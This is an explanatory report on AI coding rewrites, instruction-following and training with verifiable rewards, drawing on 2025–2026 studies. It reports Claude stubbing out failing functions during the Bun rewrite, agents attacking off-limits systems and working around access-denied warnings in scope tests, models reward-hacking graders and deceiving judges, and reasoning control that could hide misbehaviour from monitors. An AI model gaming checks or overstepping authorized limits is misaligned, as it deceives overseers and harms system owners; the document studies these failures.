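Most of the design came from the old program. Sumner deliberately kept its architecture and asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation, so his team could still navigate the code. He also decided to convert everything at once, and spent about three hours with Claude working out how to write each common Zig pattern in Rust.

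Claude did make some structural decisions. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program is responsible for each piece of data, and Claude worked out how to apply them to Bun's data structures. It also divided the program, which had compiled as a single unit, into about 100 units with no circular dependencies. Sumner had tried this before the rewrite, but his version was not good enough. So Claude could solve a hard problem of code organization when the goal was clear and a compiler could check the result.

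When Claude had to make every unit compile, however, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones. It also wrote long comments to defend awkward workarounds. The compiler accepted the empty functions, so a person had to notice and correct the pattern. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem was gone within hours.

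The tests missed some faults too. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one), all of which his team has since fixed. In one case, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the old program used a larger number. That cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

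In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch faults in a million lines of unreviewed code when it missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Sumner says that he read much of the code himself and that two reviewing agents checked every line. His tests are better evidence that the two versions behave alike than that either is free of bugs. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team and isn't a neutral critic, but if his low opinion of the old code is right, a faithful translation would have kept many of its weaknesses, and they would be no evidence of how well Claude designs software.

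GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot coding agent was even larger. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that it produced 800,000 lines of Rust and that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub directed most of the work himself, with a team behind him, over about three and a half months, and spent roughly $120,000 on tokens and three weeks of his own time.

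Here too, much of the design came from the old program. The team replaced one component at a time while continuing to publish new releases, so each new component had to work with the old ones around it. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many for a reviewer to study closely in a short time. The project's success shows that this kind of supervision can work when there is a trusted older version to compare against.

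Engineer's Codex makes the same point about rewrites in general. The existing program acts as a specification, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new program has no such specification, so somebody has to decide what it should do, how its parts should fit together and whether a given feature should exist.

In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, a model has to reproduce an existing program's behaviour without seeing its source code, so it must work out the structure itself. This demands more design than Sumner's translation did. But the benchmark scores the program's output, so a solution that contains six copies of the same calculation could get full marks.

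### Is the gap narrowing?

Design still lags behind coding, but the gap seems to be narrowing more in the quality of individual lines than in the structure of whole programs. METR's 24 points are the best available estimate of the gap, but only for small patches by models from 2024 and 2025. In that sample, maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that had set a record on their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

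On SlopCodeBench, which covers newer models, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests in 29 of the 196 rounds and GPT-6 Astra in 32. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by two points, compared with 19 points on Terminal-Bench in Artificial Analysis's figures. A large gain on an ordinary coding benchmark thus came with little improvement when requirements kept changing.

Astra's code was much less repetitive, though. Its verbosity of 0.16 is less than half of Sol's and slightly below the human average. Snorkel AI's figures call for some caution, because the site also lists 83% of Astra's lines as wasteful, which is impossible if wasteful and duplicated lines together make up 16%. Erosion has improved less consistently. It was lower in GPT-5.5 than in Astra, and for Opus 5.5 it depended heavily on the effort setting. Higher effort reduced erosion from 0.70 to 0.50, but it also raised the cost of each round from $0.99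 to $4.17, and the number of rounds in which the program passed all the tests fell by three.

Snorkel AI also lists results from LibraryDesignBench, which tests whether agents can design libraries (collections of reusable code) that other agents can use. This measures design more directly than counting long functions does, although an agent might be able to use a library that would confuse a person. Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate at 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 47.5% and Astra at 45.1%.

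People can make up for some of these weaknesses. Microsoft merged 535 of the 878 pull requests (61%) that its Copilot agent opened over ten months in a central part of .NET, its software platform. This rate is not comparable with METR's figures, because Microsoft's engineers could choose suitable tasks and ask for revisions. METR (2026) reported in February that recent models seem to speed up experienced developers, whereas models from early 2025 slowed them down. The true gain was probably larger than METR measured, because some developers withheld from the trial the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

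## Does better reasoning make models follow instructions more reliably?

Better reasoning does not automatically make a language model follow instructions more reliably. In 2025 experiments, training models on mathematics, or just having them write a chain of thought, sometimes made them worse at obeying simple requests such as a word limit. This trade-off seems to come mostly from how developers trained the models, and some newer models have improved at both. But in a 2026 test, even the strongest models often broke at least one rule when given several strict ones at once.

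### From understanding an instruction to following it every time

Suppose a hotel manager asks a model to answer guests' emails in at most 100 words and never to promise a refund. The model understands these instructions if it can pick out a reply that breaks them, but it may still write a 104-word reply itself. If nobody is going to check the replies, the manager needs all of them to follow the instructions, and one good reply doesn't guarantee that the next 50 will.

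Reliability falls quickly as instructions add up. Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability p, and failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. It follows the first instruction in a fraction p of its replies. In a fraction p of those, it also follows the second, so it follows both with probability p × p. Each further instruction multiplies the result by p again, so for n instructions

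P(all n followed) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98, the model follows all 10 instructions about 82% of the time, and all 50 about 36% of the time. Raising p to 0.99 increases the figure for 50 instructions to 61%. A benchmark that reports the average share of instructions followed would show a gain of only one percentage point. To follow all 50 in nine replies out of ten, the model needs a p of about 0.998. The same formula gives the chance that a model follows one instruction in all of n separate replies.

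Models follow some instructions less reliably than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o always included a title when asked, but got bullet points right 88% of the time and the number of sentences right 73% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would satisfy all three requests at once 64% of the time (1 × 0.88 × 0.73).

Failures aren't independent when they share a cause. A model that overlooks the whole list in 2% of replies, and otherwise obeys perfectly, follows all 50 instructions 98% of the time. Instructions can also conflict. It is hard to answer a guest's six complaints in 100 words, so the chance of answering them all within the limit is lower than the product of the two separate chances. A model that has misunderstood the refund rule may break it in every reply about money, however well it does in other replies.

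### Several strict rules at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the product rule on 15 models. The models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints that a program could check, such as avoiding the letter "e", writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. But p fell with each extra constraint, which cut the average success rate on individual constraints to about 92% of its previous level.

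With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Applying the product rule to that average gives 0.41 to the power of 8, which is under 0.1%. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over unequal models, so the rule has to be applied to one model at a time. For example, if one model meets each constraint 72% of the time and another 10%, their average is 41%, but the better one meets all eight 7% of the time.

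GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Planning before writing made no difference, while correcting a draft or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more constraints. Ordinary office instructions should be easier, because these tasks were deliberately awkward and the models met even a single constraint only 71% of the time.

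More realistic tests also show a gap between following most requirements and following all of them. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules that applied to its work. At about 19 rules per run, only 6% of runs would have no violations if failures were independent. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88% on business cases with partial credit, but all three models in the study scored much lower when an answer had to meet every item on the rubric.

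### The trade-off between mathematics and obedience

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to reason about mathematics also follow instructions about the form of their answers. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, each combining a problem, from school arithmetic to the AIME, with one to three constraints, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of prompts. The constraints also lowered its share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

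Fu and colleagues see a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, but some of their evidence would look the same without one. They point out that several models both solved the problem and met the constraints less often than they did only one of the two. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, met the constraints in 27.9% of prompts and solved 32.1% of the problems. If the two were unrelated, it would do both in 9% of cases, only solve the problem in 23% and only meet the constraints in 19%. Across all 23 models, those that were better at mathematics also generally followed instructions better, with a correlation of about 0.77 between the two scores.

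Their training experiments are stronger evidence, because they compare a model with trained copies of itself. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training on mathematics | All constraints met (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |
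| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Every kind of training improved the model's mathematics but made it follow instructions less reliably. The format reward, a small bonus for putting markers around the reasoning, prevented most of this loss even though it was unrelated to the users' constraints. It also reduced the gain in mathematics. The other three models in the experiment lost about two points at most, or nine prompts out of 420, so the evidence for the loss depends heavily on this one model.

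Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under different limits on the length of its answers. Raising the limit from about 1,000 tokens to about 8,000 lowered the share of prompts in which the model met all the constraints from 19.0% to 14.3%, but raised its mathematics score from 28.7% to 39.8%. The researchers suspect that a model loses track of a constraint when thousands of tokens separate the constraint from the answer. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance with them from 43.8% to 59.3%, so in many cases the model was able to satisfy constraints it had at first missed. But its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

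Step-by-step reasoning can make models follow instructions less reliably, even without extra training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave models the same instructions with and without a request to reason step by step. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the score of every model but one. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped with tasks such as producing valid code formats or using a rare letter six times, but it hurt when a model focused on content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful explanation to an answer that was supposed to contain only a quotation.

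To find out why, Li and colleagues measured the attention weight on the words of the constraints while the model wrote its answer. The weight was lower after a chain of thought, which may partly explain the failures. However, a transformer's attention weights always add up to one, so a long chain of thought takes some weight away from everything before it, and a lower weight doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the instruction.

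Reasoning about the constraints can help. When Qwen2.5-7B reviewed its own reasoning and answer, its IFEval score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without any reasoning. But the same kind of review lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions.

### Training that rewards obedience

If the trade-off came from rewarding only correct answers, rewarding models for following instructions should reduce it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They first built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that IFEval does not contain, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although some models with two billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded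 that most models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint and followed unfamiliar ones much less reliably.

They then rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, for meeting constraints from IFEval and 29 new kinds of constraint, none of them from IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, while its score on school arithmetic fell only from 84.3% to 83.2%. However, its score on a test of general chat quality dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. A model trained this way may follow a rule against repeating any word even if that ruins the recipe it is writing. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest also rewarding overall quality to counter this.

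Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists IFBench among additional tests outside the firm's main index. The index does include GDP.pdf, a test with questions about long documents, where an answer has to pass every item on a rubric.

*ReasonIF* (2025) gave open reasoning models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use, and found that they complied less than 25% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of the company's recent models on a similar test with different instructions. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra could solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, whereas Sol discussed how to do this but failed.

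Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at research mathematics, so reasoning and this kind of instruction-following improved together. OpenAI says Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning and is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the difference. The company doesn't see the increase in control as good news, because a model that can control its written reasoning may be able to hide misbehaviour from the systems that monitor it.

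The trade-off of 2025 was therefore mostly a result of training. The size of the loss depended on the reward, the length of the reasoning and the model, and training models directly on constraints made them follow instructions better without much harm to their mathematics. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics for longer, instruction-following first got worse and then recovered, which also fits this explanation. A smaller trade-off may last, because a constraint such as a strict word limit can make a problem harder for any model or person to solve. Training has also not removed the product rule. Vasileva's results, which include strong 2026 models, suggest that models will manage long lists of strict rules only if they succeed more often on each one.

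Training also gives models habits that conflict with some instructions. In Harness-IF, all 12 models did worse on rules that went against their habits. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 78.6% of these rules, compared with 85.9% of all rules.

### Hundreds of simple instructions

Models have improved most at following long lists of very simple instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of up to 500. Even the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when the list had 500.

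Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Several newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words when the list reached 5,000, though it did worse at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of a list of 2,000. With lists longer than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report.

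GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report, yet it fails more than half the time when given seven of Vasileva's constraints. One reason is the scoring. IFScale measures the share of words included, so a score of 99% on 5,000 words still means about 50 omissions, and a test that required every word would count the report as a failure. The tasks also differ, because a model can satisfy an instruction to include "revenue" by writing it once, whereas a ban on the letter "e" applies to every word. Vasileva found that each added constraint reduced compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with rules about individual words. Arize's result is encouraging for long lists of items to include, but it is little evidence of how well models follow rules that apply throughout a text.

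### Instructions that arrive over a conversation

People often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several messages. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

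The 15 models did 39% worse on average when the information arrived gradually. They kept about 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so splitting the information was not the problem. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score and unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Ability fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, which means the models could often still solve a problem but were much less likely to do so every time.

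Reasoning did not help OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which lost about as much as the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions that the models later confused with what the user had said. Models also tended to propose a full solution too early and then stick to it. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it achieved when it had everything from the start.

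Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models have the necessary ability, and that the loss comes from a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. Their method for correcting this mismatch significantly reduced the loss across several models. Their argument is consistent with the small fall in ability that Laban and colleagues measured.

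Newer models may handle conversations better, but the evidence is harder to compare. OpenAI writes that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and dropped earlier constraints, while Astra keeps them, but it gives no score for this. The system card reports a test in which agents powered by Astra worked through a series of related tasks while the limits on what they were allowed to do changed. The agents overstepped those limits in 8.6% of cases when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. This test was harder than a simple conversation because users often didn't announce the changes, and the agents had to infer them from records and context. In a separate test, the agents adapted correctly in all 17 cases where permissions changed explicitly.

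### Staying within authorized limits

An agent with tools can also break an instruction by doing something it has no permission to do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results from a new test that used especially hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI placed another flag in the surrounding test system, where it was easier to reach but off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases. At maximum reasoning effort, it attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of cases. Astra never went beyond its target, but it solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of cases.

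Staying in scope differs from meeting a word limit. A program can check a word limit from the finished text, and a model usually gains nothing by exceeding it. In the scope test, breaking the limit was a way to get the flag, and the model had to work out for itself that the surrounding system was off limits. A more capable model may also find more ways around a restriction. Sol could therefore obey every formatting request in a prompt and still attack the wrong computer. An agent that refused to do anything would pass the scope test without being useful.

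Astra's zero applies only to this test. When agents ran into warnings such as an access-denied message during ordinary office tasks, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. OpenAI did not train Astra on traps like the one in the scope test, but it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The improvement seems to have partly carried over to new situations.

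The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found larger failures in a different simulation. Astra worked on difficult security problems in an environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. It attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. In the group of runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always considered what was in scope, yet it still often attacked, so the failures were not simply due to overlooking the limits.

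Two failures in 500 is a rate of 0.4%. If that rate applied independently to each run, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks would have a 98% chance of at least one attack. The real risk could be lower, because these were unusually tempting situations and Astra often suspected they were simulated. The institute is still studying whether that suspicion affected the model's behavior.

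## Do skills improve faster when answers can be checked automatically?

Models learn a skill faster when developers can check answers automatically and accurately. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and varied the grader. When the grader ran each program against real tests, the model's score on new problems rose from 0.49 to 0.90 out of 1. When a language model with 30 billion parameters instead predicted whether each program would pass, the score reached 0.87. With a four-billion-parameter model as the grader, the score reached only 0.70, so the improvement was about half as large as with real tests. Each result with a model as grader comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

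This supports the training-allocation explanation, since the skill and the network's design stayed the same. It doesn't show that grading is the main reason for uneven progress, because developers also choose which skills to train, and models are still weak at some skills that a program can check perfectly.

### From a check to a better model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out for a common method called GRPO. The model first writes several answers to the same problem. A program then gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Next, the algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

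Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Finally, the algorithm changes the model's parameters θ:

Δθ = η × (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

G is the number of answers, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer yᵢ given problem x. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and η sets the step size. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

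Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, and training pushes each correct answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so each correct answer has more influence when fewer are correct.

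If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, only 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will. Rad and colleagues point out that a model that never produces a correct answer will never start learning, however good the checker is.

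A group of failures may also mean that the checker is broken. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tasks that no agent could solve because the reference solution and the checker contained the same mistake, so the checker rejected every correct answer. Other tasks were genuinely hard. On one materials-science problem, all four attempts failed because the agent divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion when it should have multiplied.

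### What an unreliable grader costs

Few essay graders are as accurate as a test suite. Suppose a grader compares two answers and picks the better one with probability q. If a right choice counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the useful signal is the average, q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. It is 0.98 when q is 0.99, but only 0.2 when q is 0.6, and 0 when q is 0.5, because the grader is then guessing.

The weaker signal is 4.9 times smaller. Random scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the weaker grader needs about 24 times as many comparisons (4.9²) to give equally reliable guidance. This assumes that the scatter per comparison is similar for both graders, which is roughly true if most of it comes from chance variation in the model's answers.

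If a model needed 10,000 comparisons from the better grader to learn to write clearer explanations, it would need 240,000 from the worse one. At 15 minutes each, the 240,000 would take human readers 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. A computer, by contrast, can test a short program in seconds. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) identifies human grading time as a bottleneck that keeps developers from scaling up training on hard-to-check tasks as much as training on tasks a computer can check.

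Even perfectly attentive graders will disagree, because some want an example before a definition and others want the reverse. More careful grading is therefore not always the solution. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that rewards based on human preferences contain this disagreement as noise.

For graders that pass or fail one answer at a time, Rad and colleagues show that the signal scales with

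J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that pass) − (share of correct answers that fail)

If both shares are 1 − q, then J is 2q − 1 again. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected figures from 58 studies. In those figures, a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 competition problems failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model judging the same kind of problem failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.50.

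Rad and colleagues predict that a model will eventually learn equally well at any J above zero, but more slowly at lower values. At zero it should learn nothing, and below zero it should get worse. Their programming experiments matched the predicted turning point. Training runs have a limited budget, however, and at a J of 0.3 the trained model scored between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader. The score of 14.6 came from training with a grader that mostly erred by passing wrong programs.

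Random errors in test results can do little harm to training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the final score stayed within about one point of the score with clean tests, though the true loss could be nearly three points. On average, 60% of the signal remained, which was apparently enough over a long training run. Random errors therefore can't explain why a rich company's models lag at a hard-to-check skill unless each judgement is also expensive.

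Some models improve even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME. One suspected cause is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in over half of cases. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score after this kind of training is not always evidence that the model learned anything from the checker.

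### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Bias is worse than noise because more data does not remove it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose a judge adds half a point for every 100 words. A 500-word essay with a true quality of 7 gets 9.5, while a 900-word essay with a true quality of 6 gets 10.5. Averaging thousands of scores removes random errors but not this bias, so the longer essay still scores higher. A model trained with this judge can raise its score by writing longer essays, which is usually easier than writing better ones.

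Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, trained a model on simple arithmetic tasks with a grader that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader. A grading error that a model can trigger at will may do great damage even if the model rarely triggers it at first, because each accidental success makes the model more likely to repeat it.

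Mathematics has an advantage that an overall error rate does not capture, because its rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Such errors waste good attempts without rewarding bad ones. Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. Program tests can also accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

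A judge's score can be very misleading in creative writing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with rewards from a judge model that reasons before scoring. The trained model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models, but it did so by learning to produce text that deceived the judges, including one not used in its training.

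Training on preferences can also make mistakes harder to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two open models through successive stages of training. Their accuracy rose considerably, but other language models did not become consistently better at telling the two models' right answers from their wrong ones, and wrong answers became harder to spot after preference training.

### The argument from verifiability

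Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that language models' skills are uneven mainly because this kind of training suits some tasks better than others. Ordinary software automates tasks that a programmer can specify, he writes, while neural networks can automate tasks whose results can be verified. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Strategy and creative work mostly don't, so progress there depends on imitation or on skills carrying over from other training.

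Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, expects a similar pattern for different reasons. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day OpenAI released the model, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but suspected that it would do best in domains where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. Epoch AI's later tests on its own office work fit this expectation, but they can't confirm that verifiability is the reason, because open-ended tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to grading.

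The timing of recent progress gives the argument some support. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including one based on mathematics benchmarks. Models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as other models. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the length of task a model can complete has recently doubled every three and a half months, down from every seven.

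But the three measures that sped up consist largely of tasks with checkable answers. To show that checking caused the acceleration, Epoch would need a comparable series for skills that no program can check, and good measurements of those skills are the scarcest.

### Rubrics as a substitute for a checker

If hard-to-check skills lag because they lack a grader, a better grader should help them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this with rubrics in medicine and science. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items from a good reference answer. One way to turn the rubric into a reward is

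r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. For a question about chest pain, advice to call an ambulance might have a weight of 1, a list of warning signs 0.7 and a remark about family history 0.3. An answer with the first and last items but no list would get 1.3 / 2, or 0.65.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with such rubrics. In relative terms, its scores were up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond than after training with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best results came from a judge that read the rubric and then gave one overall rating, not from the formula.

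Another of their experiments measured how much the reference answer and the rubric each contribute. A model trained with a plain judge scored 23.9% on HealthBench. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was given a good reference answer, to 32.0% when it was given a rubric written without the reference, and to 35.9% when the rubric was written from the reference. The reference answer alone and the rubric alone therefore each gave about two thirds of the gain from combining them.

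The same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in the main training runs and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of that gain could have come from learning what this judge scores highly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having three stronger models regrade the answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in medical training, all three rejected 39% of the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit early in training, and 65% by the end. A typical mistake was giving full credit to an answer that contained only one of the two things an item asked for. With a stronger grader in training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

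Even the stronger grader did not guarantee better answers. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what an explanation should include than to list every way it could be wordy or misleading.

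All these judges were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. Still, the result resembles the proofs Tao described, which spell out trivial steps and bury the main idea. A rubric could produce that fault by rewarding coverage, though nobody has shown that the models learned it this way.

Other approaches have had modest success. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Developers can also avoid using a judge by rewarding a model when its reasoning makes a reference answer more probable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the best versions of this method only matched supervised fine-tuning on written proofs and general chat, at least for small models.

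### Where the argument falls short

Some skills remain weak even though they are easy to check. A program can verify all of Vasileva's writing constraints, yet even GPT-5.5 often broke at least one when given several. The training-allocation explanation can account for this if developers haven't trained models much on such combinations. Pyatkin and colleagues' results support that explanation, since rewarding a model for meeting constraints greatly improved its performance on unfamiliar ones.

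Factual recall is harder to improve with practice. An answer key makes it easy to grade a question about who signed an obscure treaty, but a model that has never read the name is unlikely to guess it in eight attempts. Without a key, the model can't check its own answer either. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain more from checking answers to Sudoku and AIME problems than from checking factual answers, because checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it.

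Other skills improved greatly without an automatic judge of quality. Language models wrote fluent prose before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became common, and fine-tuning on novelists' complete works later improved their literary style. In a sense, imitation can also be checked automatically, because the model's prediction can be compared with the next token a person wrote. Imitation can bring a model close to the quality of its examples, but it doesn't reward the model for writing something better.

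Progress on hard-to-check work may also be greater than it looks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that ability at tasks such as proposing research ideas could build up unnoticed and then appear suddenly. If a proposal is useful only when all ten of its parts are sound, and the parts fail independently, raising each part's reliability from 80% to 90% still leaves only 35% of proposals useful. Raising it to 97% makes 74% of them useful.

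Karpathy has since added a commercial factor to his theory. In the transcript in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) attributes jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Companies build more training tasks for programming partly because it is valuable, and leave out many other tasks that they could check just as easily. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy says that a large amount of chess data had gone into the training, though some people took the improvement for general progress. Chess was just as easy to check before GPT-4, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the improvement.

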